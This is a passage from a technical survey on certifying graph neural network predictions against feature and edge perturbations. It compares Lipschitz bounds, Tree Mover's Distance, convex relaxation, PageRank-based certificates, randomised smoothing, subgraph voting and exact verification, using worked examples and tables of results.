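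If the absolute values of the coefficients that feed each output feature add up to at most 1, the bound for a whole network grows only in proportion to its depth. For graph convolutional layers on a single graph, each logit then changes by at most K · ‖E‖ · m, where m is the length of the longest column of X. Two logits can each move this far towards each other, so a prediction is safe if its margin exceeds 2K · ‖E‖ · m.

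This is a computable certificate for one prediction, although Velasco and colleagues do not use it as one. As before, it is limited because no logit can exceed m in absolute value. No margin can therefore exceed 2m, and the certificate guarantees nothing once K · ‖E‖ reaches 1.

Their work also shows that an attack can change many edges and still have a small spectral norm. Two random graphs with 1,000 nodes, in which each possible edge is present with probability 1/2, disagree on about 250,000 edges. If both adjacency matrices are divided by the number of nodes, as in the paper, the spectral norm of their difference is only about 0.045, because the random differences largely cancel. Velasco and colleagues prove that this norm shrinks to zero as the graphs grow, and that a network's outputs on the graphs converge. A certificate based on ‖E‖ could therefore cover a huge number of random edits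 in a dense graph but fail to cover one edit in a sparse graph.

In an experiment with two small artificial graphs, a network trained with a penalty on the constants in the bound was more stable than one trained without it when random noise was added to the matrices. It explained a slightly smaller share of the variation in the test data, 0.654 compared with 0.687. The task was to predict numbers, not classes, so there were no margins to certify.

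### Published bounds for GCNs and GINs

Abbahaddou and colleagues extended their analysis of feature attacks to edges. For a GCN whose weight norms have product L, their proof limits the change in the output to

L · ‖X‖ · ‖E‖ · (1 + K · L).

With all norms equal to 1, this is (K + 1) · ‖E‖ · ‖X‖, which is looser than the bound derived above. On the path it gives 4.0 instead of 2.7. The gap widens when the norms are larger, because the formula contains L² where one factor of L is enough. The proof also assumes that the norms are at least 1 from the second layer on, but this condition is missing from the theorem.

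As with feature attacks, the paper uses this inequality only to bound average robustness. Comparing the worst-case change with a node's margin would give a certificate for that node, though it would usually guarantee nothing.

GCORN, an orthonormal network, still did well against attacks on edges. When attackers changed 10% of the edges, it was the most accurate of seven methods in 8 of 12 comparisons. Under Mettack, which chooses its edits using gradients through the training process, accuracy on Cora was 77.3% for GCORN and 73.0% for an ordinary GCN. But on PubMed, GCORN reached only 71.8%, while GNNGuard, a defence that prunes suspicious edges, reached 84.8%. Limiting the weights makes a network react less strongly to an edit, but a defence that detects the false edges can avoid much more of the damage.

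*A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to the hidden vectors during both training and use. For two GCN layers, the proof limits the change in the output before noise to 2L · ‖X‖ · ε, where ε is the attacker's budget. This matches the bound derived above for K = 2 if ε limits ‖E‖. However, the theorem defines the budget on the original adjacency matrix, while the proof applies it to the normalised one without relating the two. Adding or removing any single edge changes the original matrix by 1 in norm, so the theorem, taken literally, gives every edit a size at which the two-layer certificate is empty.

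They express the result as a KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For two Gaussians with the same variance β whose centres are a distance D apart, it equals D²/(2β). More noise makes the divergence smaller, which is their explanation for why noise helps. On the path, D is at most 2.7, so with β = 1 the divergence is at most 3.6. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the change in any class's probability by 1.35, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1. With β = 10 the bound drops to 0.43, but the noise then has a standard deviation of 3.2, larger than any margin the network can have.

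For two GIN layers, Ennadir and colleagues obtain a larger limit:

L · ‖X‖ · ε · (2a + ε).

Here a is the spectral norm of A + I, the unscaled matrix that a GIN uses in place of Â. The derivation is the same, except that this matrix can enlarge a change by a factor of up to a on the original graph and up to a + ε on the edited one. On the path, a = 1 + √2 and removing an edge gives ε = 1, so the limit is 5.8 · L · ‖X‖.

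They conclude from the two formulas that GCNs are more robust to edits than GINs. But the GIN's unscaled sums also produce larger logits. A two-layer GIN can have margins of up to √2 · a² · L · ‖X‖, so ε(2a + ε) should be compared with a². The bound can certify something only if a exceeds about 2.41ε. On the path with one edge removed, these two quantities are equal, so the GIN bound certifies nothing, and neither does the GCN bound. In denser graphs a is larger, and one edge matters relatively less for both kinds of network.

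Abbahaddou's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, presents GCORN and a second defence, RobustCRF, which corrects a trained network's predictions on the assumption that similar graphs should receive similar predictions. RobustCRF does not provide a certificate.

Ennadir and colleagues report certified accuracy against added and deleted edges on Cora and CiteSeer, and their noisy network scores higher than an ordinary GCN. Those certificates come from randomised smoothing, which counts the edited edges directly and does not use ‖E‖ or the weight norms.

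## Can a distance between whole graphs give a usable certificate?

A distance between whole graphs can in principle give a usable certificate, at least for graph neural networks that sum the vectors of each node's neighbours, but nobody seems to have measured how many graphs such a certificate covers. As Brau and colleagues point out, the margin argument also works with distances other than ℓp norms. It requires a distance between inputs and a bound on how much the logits change per unit of that distance. For graph classification, a good distance should ignore how the nodes are numbered and allow graphs of different sizes.

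### Why matrix norms fit badly

The spectral norm of the difference between two graphs' adjacency matrices depends on how the nodes are numbered, and it is undefined when the graphs have different numbers of nodes. For example, renumbering a three-node path so that the middle node is node 1 instead of node 2 changes the adjacency matrix by a matrix with spectral norm √2, although the graph is the same and a GNN gives it the same label. Removing an edge can change the label, but the difference then has a norm of only 1.

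Some researchers therefore combine the spaces of matrices of different sizes into one. Levie (2023), in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*, objects that this always puts graphs with different numbers of nodes far apart, although most GNNs hardly react to one extra node in a large graph.

### The Tree Mover's Distance

Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, compare graphs through the information that reaches each node, which they represent as a computation tree. The tree has the node at its root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on. A node can reappear lower in its own tree. For example, on the path a–b–c, the tree of a has b as the root's only child, and b has the children a and c. A network with K layers needs trees with K + 1 levels.

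The distance between two trees is the distance between the feature vectors at their roots, plus a weight times the lowest total cost of matching their subtrees one to one. Optimal transport finds this matching. The cost of matching two subtrees is again a tree distance, so the calculation repeats down to the leaves. If one root has fewer children, blank trees fill the gap, each a single node with a zero feature vector. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the lowest total cost of matching all the trees of one graph to all the trees of the other in the same way.

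TMD does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, and blank trees let it compare graphs of different sizes. It can be zero for two different graphs. For example, every node has the same tree in a ring of six identical nodes and in two separate triangles made of the same kind of node. This is harmless for robustness, because a GNN of this type also gives such graphs the same output.

The theorem covers a version of the GIN, the network that adds neighbours' vectors without scaling them. After the last layer, one more learned function acts on the sum over all nodes. If C is the product of the learned functions' Lipschitz constants and h(G) is the output for graph G, then

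‖h(G) − h(G′)‖ ≤ C · TMD(G, G′).

The weights in the tree distance come from counting routes through the network. Over two layers, a node's own features have one route, staying at the node both times. A neighbour's features have two, because they can arrive in either layer, and features from two steps away have one. These counts, 1, 2 and 1, form a row of Pascal's triangle, and each weight is the ratio of one count to the count before it, which gives 2 at the top of the tree and 1/2 one level down.

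The theorem needs a condition that Chuang and Jegelka do not state. The proof assigns blank nodes a zero vector in every layer, so the functions inside the message-passing layers must map zero to zero. This rules out ordinary biases in those functions, though the final function can have one. Suppose that two nodes have feature 0, that the first layer's function adds 1, and that the other functions change nothing. A two-layer network then outputs 4 if an edge joins the nodes and 2 if it does not, even though the TMD between the two graphs is zero because all the features are zero.

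Chuang and Jegelka also say that the bound carries over to networks that average instead of adding, if the matching costs are averaged too. This fails when the sets have different sizes. Suppose one graph has a single node with feature 1, and another has two unconnected nodes with features 1 and 0. Adding a blank node to the first set makes the two sets identical, so the distance is zero, but the averages are 1 and 1/2.

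### A certificate for a three-node graph

Suppose that every node on the path a–b–c has the single feature 1, and remove the edge b–c. For a two-layer network, the cheapest matching pairs each node with itself:

- The tree of a loses one leaf at the bottom, which costs 2 × 1/2 = 1.
- The tree of b loses the child c, which has one leaf below it. This costs 2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3.
- The tree of c loses the child b, which has two leaves below it. This costs 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

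The total is 8. The bound is tight here, because the removal lowers the output from 17 to 9 in a network whose functions return their inputs unchanged. The operator-norm bound from the previous section, followed by the same sum over nodes, allows a change of 17.5.

To turn the theorem into a certificate, take a classifier with two classes and one score, whose sign gives the class. The prediction cannot change as long as

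TMD(G, G′) < |h(G)| / C.

With several classes, the right-hand side is M/(√2 · C), as for images. This radius is measured in TMD, but an attacker's budget is a number of edits. Comparing the two requires knowing the largest TMD that the budget can produce.

On the path, removing either edge gives a distance of 8 and adding the edge a–c gives 10, so 10 is the largest distance one edit can produce. A score above 10 · C is therefore certified against any one edit. If the network only adds and its last step subtracts a threshold of 5, the score is 12 and the certificate holds. With a threshold of 8, the score is 9, and the certificate covers the removals but not the addition. The prediction is still safe, because the addition would raise the score, but the bound does not account for the direction of the change.

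### From one edit to a budget

Computing TMD for every edited graph would be slow. Chuang and Jegelka needed 0.34 seconds per pair of graphs with about 30 nodes, and 32 seconds per pair with about 284. Rerunning the network already shows exactly whether a single edit changes the prediction, so a TMD certificate is useful only if it covers all combinations of edits at once.

The bound for a removed edge makes this possible. It counts how often each end of the edge appears in the other nodes' trees and multiplies each count by the size of the subtree that disappears. On the path it gives 10 instead of 8, because it counts some lost subtrees twice. Removing an edge can only make the remaining trees smaller, so the bounds computed on the original graph still hold after other edges are deleted. If an attacker may delete k edges, we can therefore compute the bound for every edge of the original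 graph and add up the k largest values. Because TMD satisfies the triangle inequality, this sum is valid for every choice of k deletions.

Additions are harder to bound because each new edge enlarges the trees that later edits affect. With two layers and features of length at most 1, one edit moves the graph by at most 4(d + 1), where d is the largest degree in the graph while the edge is present. If the attacker can never push a degree above 4, five edits move the graph by at most 100. A limit on degrees is natural for molecules but not for social networks, where the bound has to allow for k new edges at one node.

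As with images, the distance between the classes limits the certificates. If a classifier correctly labels two graphs from different classes, their certified radii add up to at most the TMD between them. If that distance is smaller than the combined size of two edits, measured in TMD, this method cannot certify one edit at both graphs for any network. Anyone with a labelled dataset could check this before training a network.

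### What the experiments measured

To test whether TMD predicts how GNNs behave, Chuang and Jegelka trained GINs on MUTAG, a collection of molecules, and compared random pairs of graphs. The difference in output correlated strongly with TMD and hardly at all with an earlier graph distance. They did not test how many predictions TMD certifies.

They also dropped random nodes and edges and changed random node attributes. The resulting output changes stayed below a line whose slope was the largest ratio of output change to TMD in a sample of graphs. But such a ratio is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the line can't certify anything.

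In a third test, they trained networks on one group of chemicals and tested them on others. The labels in each group showed which chemicals cause cancer in male or female mice or rats. The TMD-based distance between groups correlated at 0.71 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.49 for the earlier distance. This supports TMD as a measure of the differences between graphs that affect a GNN, and is a good reason to try it for certificates.

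### The cut distance for large dense graphs

Levie uses a distance that is insensitive to fine detail. Given two graphs on the same n nodes and any two sets of those nodes, we can count the edges between the sets in each graph and divide the difference by n². The cut norm is the largest such value over all choices of sets. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm over all ways of lining up the nodes, and it extends to graphs of different sizes by treating each graph as a function on a square, called a graphon. A similar term measures the difference in node features.

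Levie proves that message-passing networks are Lipschitz with respect to this distance. According to *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* (2024), the Lipschitz constant depends only on the number of layers and the Lipschitz constants of the update functions. *A Note on Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also covers directed graphs.

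One edit changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a budget of k edits can move a graph with n nodes by a distance of at most 2k/n². For 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edits, the distance is at most 0.02.

In sparse graphs, however, this distance is too small to be informative. Cora, with all 5,429 of its links, is only 0.0015 away from a graph with no edges. The theorem assumes that each layer divides the sum over neighbours by the number of nodes in the whole graph. In a graph of Cora's size, a paper with four links would receive 4/2,708 of a typical neighbour's vector. Such a network is very stable against edits because it hardly uses the edges.

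Other limit theories can handle sparse graphs, such as Le and Jegelka's (2023), which treats graphs as operators. Results of this kind usually describe how quickly a network's outputs converge as graphs grow, which does not bound what an attacker can do to a single graph. The constants can also be poor. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (2025) proves a Lipschitz bound in cut distance for a more expressive family of networks, but notes that the constant can become very large and is probably not tight.

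### Telling graphs apart is a different problem

A certificate needs an upper limit on how far the output moves. Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, study both an upper and a lower limit:

c · d(x, x′)^α ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C · d(x, x′)^β.

With β = 1, the right-hand side is the Lipschitz condition, and all the networks they analyse satisfy it. The left-hand side requires different inputs to get different outputs. Many GNNs satisfy it only with α above 1, a weaker, Hölder condition. At a distance of 0.01, for example, the guaranteed difference in outputs is proportional to 0.01 if α = 1, but only to 0.001 if α = 3/2.

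The sets {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε} show how this happens. Suppose a network sums ReLU(x − b) over the elements of a set. If b is above 2ε, both sums are zero. If b is below −2ε, every ReLU is active and the sums are equal again, because the elements of each set add up to zero. For ε = 0.01 and b drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, only 2% of the choices separate the sets. Davidson and Dym therefore average over random weights, and find α = 3/2 for sums of ReLUs. In GNNs that add neighbours' vectors, α grows with depth, and with smooth activations it at least doubles with every extra layer. Davidson and Dym's SortMPNN, which sorts the neighbours' values instead of adding them, keeps α = 1.

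A large α does not weaken any certificate, since even a constant network, which has no lower limit, is perfectly stable. The lower limit matters for accuracy and the size of the margins. If the network maps two graphs from different classes to nearly the same vector, a last layer with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give both a large margin. Davidson and Dym built pairs of graphs like this. Sum-based GNNs failed to learn to separate them, while SortMPNN separated them easily.

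### A worked case: edit distance for text

Text has the same two difficulties as graphs, because its changes are discrete and its length varies. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained text classifiers with certificates stated directly in Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

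Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies a convolution and ReLU, sums the results over all positions, and multiplies the sum by a weight matrix to get the logits. Inside the network, they measure the distance between two sequences of vectors by the alignment with the smallest total change. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. A missing character therefore counts as a zero vector, just as a missing subtree does in TMD.

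The bound is a product of one factor for each step. One edit changes the character vectors by at most M_E, the larger of the greatest length of a character vector and the greatest distance between two of them. The convolution contributes Σ‖K_t‖, where K_t is the matrix it applies to the t-th character in its window. The last step contributes the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by the product, rounded down. Dividing each layer by its factor during training makes the whole bound at most 1.

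The bound is correct for replacements, but it can fail for insertions and deletions, because these shift the rest of the text within the window. For example, if the letters x and y have the values ½ and −½, and the convolution subtracts the seventh letter in its window from the first, then the sum over positions after ReLU is 3 for the text xyxyxyxyxyxy. Inserting one y in the middle raises the sum to 6, a change of 3, but the theorem allows a change of at most 2. For one convolutional layer, replacing Σ‖K_t‖ with Σ t‖K_t‖ corrects the bound, but can make it up to ten times larger for a window of ten characters. GNNs avoid the problem because a sum over neighbours doesn't depend on their order, so a new neighbour does not shift the others.

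The table gives accuracy in per cent. For each dataset, it uses the norm that certified the most at one edit. The exact values come from trying every possible edit. The Lipschitz columns use the original bound, so their values are not proven for insertions and deletions.

| Data | Ordinary | One edit, exact | One edit, Lipschitz | Two edits, attack | Two edits, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
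| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

At one edit, all the Lipschitz values are below the exact ones, so the totals show no sign of false certificates. The Fake-News results cover only 50 texts. On AG-News, the Lipschitz method took about 0.01 seconds per text, while trying every edit took 29 seconds and up to 85,686 runs of the network. Trying every pair of edits was too slow.

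The constraint lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, unconstrained networks reached 86% to 89% but certified nothing, while constrained ones reached 63% to 67%. Longer texts were easier to certify, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to each character mattering less. The networks tested have only one convolutional layer and process text character by character. Extending the method to current language models would require bounds for attention and for the tokeniser, which groups characters before the network processes them. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses a smoothed classifier to certify text against the same edits.

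One could run a similar experiment with TMD by training a GIN without biases in its message-passing layers, dividing each layer by its Lipschitz constant, and using a loss that rewards large margins. For molecules with bounded degrees, the bounds above would then convert each margin into a number of edges.

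## How do Lipschitz certificates for graphs compare with other certificates?

Lipschitz certificates take less computation than the alternatives, but they handle flipped words and edited edges badly. The alternatives have certified predictions on real graphs against both kinds of change. Most of them cover a set of permitted changes, such as "at most 12 flipped words", whereas a Lipschitz certificate covers every change within a given distance, including changes that cannot happen.

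For example, suppose the gap between two logits is 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 3, where the three features are binary, and the input is (0, 1, 1). The gap is 1. Flipping the first feature raises it to 4, and flipping either of the others raises it to 2. No combination of flips lowers the gap, so none can change the prediction. But the gap's Lipschitz constant is √11, about 3.3, so the certified radius is only 0.30. A single flip has length 1, so the Lipschitz certificate doesn't cover even one. The radius is this small because the gap falls fastest when the first feature moves below 0 and the other two move above 1, which binary features cannot do.

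### Convex relaxation for flipped words

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) certifies GCNs with binary features and fixed edges. The attacker may flip up to Q feature entries in total and up to q at any one node. The prediction is safe if the smallest margin such an attacker can reach is positive against every other class.

Finding this minimum exactly is hard because the features are discrete and ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann relax the problem by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and replacing each ReLU with looser linear constraints. For example, if a neuron's input v can range from −1 to 3, its output must be at least 0, at least v, and at most 3(v + 1)/4. At v = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxed output can be anything from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed problem is a linear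 programme that includes every real attack and some impossible ones, so its minimum is never above the true worst-case margin. Zügner and Günnemann prove that allowing fractional features does not loosen the bound, because some optimal solution always consists of whole flips.

Any feasible solution of the linear programme's dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, so a certificate can be computed without solving the programme. Zügner and Günnemann use a fixed formula for the dual variables, so a certificate takes about as much computation as one run of the network per class, limited to the target node's neighbourhood. Compared with optimising the dual, this formula lowered the average number of certified flips by 0.5 on Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,995 papers, and by 2.3 on PubMed.

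They also trained networks with a hinge loss on the worst-case margin. They applied this loss to unlabelled nodes too, with a smaller target margin. The table gives results for Q = 12. The limit per node was 1% of the features, which is five on PubMed and more than 12 on the other two graphs.

| Data | Certified nodes, ordinary training | Certified nodes, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust |
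|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The certified shares include wrong predictions. On Cora-ML, the robust network classifies about 85% of all nodes correctly, so some of the 91% of nodes that are certified must have wrong predictions that provably cannot change.

To see how loose the bound is, Zügner and Günnemann turned each dual solution into a set of flips and ran the real network on it. If the prediction changed, the node was provably not robust. With ordinary training, at most 30% of nodes were neither certified robust nor shown to be non-robust at any budget. The global Lipschitz bound would cover the same 12 flips only if the margin exceeded √2 · √12 · L, or about 4.9L.

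### Edge budgets through PageRank

*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies against edited edges. Its method works only for networks that process node features separately from the graph. In the paper's main example, π-PPNP, a small neural network first computes logits for each node from that node's features alone. Each node's final logits are then a weighted average of every node's initial logits.

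The weights come from personalised PageRank. A random walk starts at the target node, follows a random edge with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps back to the target. Each node's weight is the share of time the walk spends there.

Suppose that target t links to a and b, which link only back to t, and that the gap between two logits is 0.5 at t, 1 at a and −1 at b. The walk spends 54% of its time at t and 23% at each neighbour, so the final gap at t is 0.27. If an attacker removes the link from t to a, the walk spends 46% of its time at b, so the gap falls to −0.19 and the prediction changes.

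The attacker therefore tries to steer the walk towards nodes with low gaps. This is a Markov decision process, a problem of choosing an action in each state to maximise a long-run reward. Here the states are nodes and the actions are edits to a node's outgoing edges. The algorithm computes the expected reward from every node on the current graph, makes whichever permitted edits help the attacker most at each node, and repeats until nothing changes.

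If only the number of edits per node is limited, this method finds the worst graph exactly, in polynomial time. Every node then gets either a certificate or a successful attack. The worst graph for a given pair of classes is the same for all target nodes, so 42 runs cover every node in Cora-ML, which has seven classes. Limiting the total number of edits makes the problem NP-hard, because edits at one node leave fewer for the others. For that case, Bojchevski and Günnemann use a linear relaxation that gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

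The method also covers label propagation, which spreads the known labels instead of logits through the graph, and feature propagation, which spreads the features and then applies a linear classifier. It doesn't cover an ordinary GCN, because the ReLUs between the graph steps make the margin non-linear in the PageRank weights.

In the experiments, a node with d edges had a budget of d − 11 + s edits, or zero if this was negative. At s = 10 the attacker could therefore remove all but one of the edges at every node at once, except that it could not remove the edges of a spanning tree, which keeps the graph connected. Training on the worst-case margin at this setting raised the share of certified nodes by about 13%. On CiteSeer it also raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss. Lowering α made more nodes robust because the walk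 then returns to the target more often. It reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%.

### Smoothing by random edge flips

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN because it certifies a vote over the GNN's predictions on noisy graphs, rather than the GNN itself. Gaussian noise doesn't suit edges, which are either present or absent. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead leave each pair of nodes unchanged with probability β, and otherwise remove the edge between them or add one if there is none.

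The certificate follows from how much an edit can change the probability of each noisy graph. With β = 0.7, one edit multiplies or divides that probability by 0.7/0.3, about 2.3. Suppose the wrong labels together get 8% of the votes. In the worst case, the GNN gives these labels on exactly the noisy graphs whose probability rises most. One edit can raise their share to 19%, two edits to 44%, three to 47% and four to 63%. The certificate therefore covers three edits, since a fourth could give the wrong labels a majority. Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the GNN, no method can certify more from the vote shares and this noise alone.

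This noise is severe for sparse graphs. In Cora, flipping 30% of all node pairs would add about 1.1 million false edges to a graph with 5,429 real ones. The method can instead randomise only the pairs that include the target node, which adds about 800 false neighbours. The certificate then covers only edits to those pairs.

With a GCN on Cora, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 55%, 50% and 49% for 5, 10 and 15 edited edges. With a GIN on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, they report 45%, 45% and 40%. The MUTAG figures are weak because the dataset has only two classes, so a classifier that gave every test molecule the more common label would have a certified accuracy of at least 50% however many edges were edited.

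### Intercepting messages

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* also takes a vote over noisy copies of the graph, but its certificate uses how GNNs pass information along edges. The attacker controls a few nodes and can change their features without limit, but cannot change the edges. Each noisy copy deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of each node's features with probability p_a. An attacked node can affect the target in a given copy only if its features are visible and some path to the target survives.

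On the path a–b–c, with both probabilities at 1/2, the features of c reach a with probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.125, and those of b reach a with probability 0.25. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* assumes that every attacked message that arrives can move a vote from the top class to the runner-up, so the top class must lead by more than twice the probability of arrival. The prediction at a is therefore safe from an attack on c if the lead is more than 25 percentage points, and from an attack on b if it is more than 50. For an attack on a itself, the lead would have to exceed 100 points, so no certificate is possible at this setting.

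The node-to-node Lipschitz bound follows the same pattern, with a radius of 2.97 for c and 1.46 for b. But the Lipschitz certificate covers only feature changes within that radius, while the interception certificate covers feature changes of any size.

Certificates this strong require a lot of noise. If the method only hides features and deletes no edges, certifying against ten nodes requires hiding more than 93% of nodes in each copy on average. Deleting edges helps against distant attackers, and removing some edges from the graph beforehand helps further because it leaves fewer paths. The certificates are fast to compute for a smoothing method, taking 17 seconds on Cora-ML, while an earlier smoothing method took up to 25 minutes.

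### Voting over subgraphs

*AGNNCert* replaces random copies with a fixed division of the graph. In one version, a hash function assigns each edge to one of T subgraphs by turning the edge's name into a number in a fixed but irregular way. The GNN classifies the target in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Adding or removing an edge affects only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote. If the top class leads by 400 votes to 100, for example, adding or removing up to 149 edges cannot change the prediction. The guarantee is certain because the method uses no sampling.

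Adding a node or changing a node's features counts as changing every edge attached to that node, so one false account with many links could use up the budget. A second version prevents this by splitting each edge into two directed edges and putting all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph, so a false account affects only one subgraph however many links it has.

*AGNNCert* reports about 70% certified accuracy for node classification at a perturbation size of 200, and about 60% for graph classification at a size of 10. In the edge version, the size counts the added or removed edges together with all the edges of added, deleted or altered nodes. The paper also runs the method on a graph of Amazon products with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges.

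A size of 200 requires a lead of about 400 votes, so at least 400 subgraphs. Dividing a graph the size of Cora this way would leave each subgraph with about 14 edges on average. Most nodes would have no neighbours in most subgraphs, so the vote would depend almost entirely on each node's own features. That alone would make it stable against edits to the graph. The guarantee in the edge version also can't cover changes to the target's own features, because the target appears in every subgraph and such changes could affect every vote.

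### Exact verification

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) removes the looseness altogether. Its program, GNNev, gives every neuron a numerical variable and every edge that the attacker may change a yes-or-no variable. A solver then looks for a permitted change that makes another class's logit equal or exceed that of the predicted class. If there is none, the prediction is robust; otherwise, the solver returns an attack.

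The search becomes slow as the neighbourhood grows, so GNNev starts with the last layer alone, using only lower and upper bounds on that layer's inputs. If no attack exists even in this simplified problem, the prediction is safe and the search ends. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and searches again. The bounds widen quickly with depth. With one deletion allowed, their average width for a network that sums neighbours' vectors on Cora was 0.58 after the first layer, 7.5 after the second and 92 after the third.

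GNNev handles networks that sum, average or take the maximum over neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested it on three-layer networks with a limit of 300 seconds per prediction. With summing and up to two deleted edges, GNNev settled every node in Cora within 40 seconds and every node in CiteSeer within 120. From each of two fraud datasets, with 11,944 and 45,954 nodes, they tested 1,000 nodes that had at most 200 nodes within three steps. Small graphs can be harder to verify when the task is to classify the whole graph, because the prediction depends on every node. On ENZYMES, a biochemical dataset with about 33 nodes per graph, GNNev settled only 152 of 600 graphs when the attacker could delete five edges.

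On Cora, 94% of predictions survived any one deletion, and 83% survived any set of up to ten. But to match an earlier verifier, this test compared the predicted class with only one of the six other classes, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of predictions that are robust against all six. MUTAG has only two classes, so the test there was complete, and 6 of 188 predictions survived any one deletion. The network was not trained for robustness.

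GNNev also accepts continuous features, each with a permitted range. In the Amazon fraud data, letting the length of the username vary from 1 to 10 was enough to change 29.1% of predictions in a network that averages neighbours.

For added edges, the guarantee covers only a chosen set of candidate edges. The experiments used one random missing edge per node, or three for graph classification. Liu and colleagues note that a newer verifier, RobLight, outperforms theirs but handles only structural changes.

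### Why the budgets are not comparable

The percentages above do not rank the methods, because a budget of the same size can mean very different attacks:

- One attacked node in message interception may change all its features, which for a Cora paper could mean 1,433 flips. Zügner and Günnemann count each flip separately.
- Bojchevski and Günnemann allow edits at every node simultaneously, while Wang and colleagues limit the total.
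- GNNev and the PageRank method treat edges as directed, so removing a link in both directions takes two edits.
- Some results count all stable predictions and others only the correct ones.

Smoothing and voting also certify a different classifier from the original GNN. Their guarantees apply only if the user deploys the vote.

| Method | Changes covered | Guarantee | Computation | Restrictions on the model |
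|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound and margin | features, within a Euclidean distance; edges only weakly | certain | one run for all nodes | needs a finite Lipschitz bound, and large margins to be useful |
| Convex relaxation (Zügner and Günnemann) | flips of binary features | certain | about one run per class on the target's neighbourhood | GCN-type layers with ReLU |
| PageRank (Bojchevski and Günnemann) | added and removed edges | certain; exact for per-node budgets | one optimisation per ordered pair of classes for all nodes; with a total budget, linear programmes for each node | final logits must be linear in PageRank |
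| Edge-flip smoothing (Wang and colleagues) | added and removed edges | probabilistic | many runs on noisy graphs | any GNN, used as a vote |
| Message interception | any feature change at a few nodes | probabilistic | fewer noisy runs than earlier smoothing | any message-passing GNN, used as a vote |
| Subgraph voting (*AGNNCert*) | edges, nodes and features | certain | one run per subgraph | any message-passing GNN, used as a vote |
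| Exact verification (Liu and colleagues) | feature ranges; edges from a chosen set | certain and exact | seconds to minutes per prediction, sometimes no answer | sum, mean or maximum, with ReLU |

"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic, as it does for images.

The Lipschitz certificate suits continuous features best, such as sensor readings, in a graph whose edges the attacker cannot change. A single run gives every node a radius, whereas GNNev needs a separate search for each node and a range chosen in advance for each feature. For word flips, convex relaxation takes only a little more computation and uses the constraint that each feature is 0 or 1. For edge edits, all the structural methods in the table have a clearer advantage, because they count edits directly instead of converting them into the norm of a matrix difference.

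We don't know how much accuracy a user would gain or lose by choosing the Lipschitz certificate. *AGNNCert* compares what earlier certified defences can do, but all of them rely on smoothing or voting. A fair test would apply the relaxation and the Lipschitz bound to the same trained GCN, with the same number of flips.

PGNNCert and the work of Gosch and colleagues on poisoned labels address attacks that change the training data. None of the certificates in the table covers such attacks.
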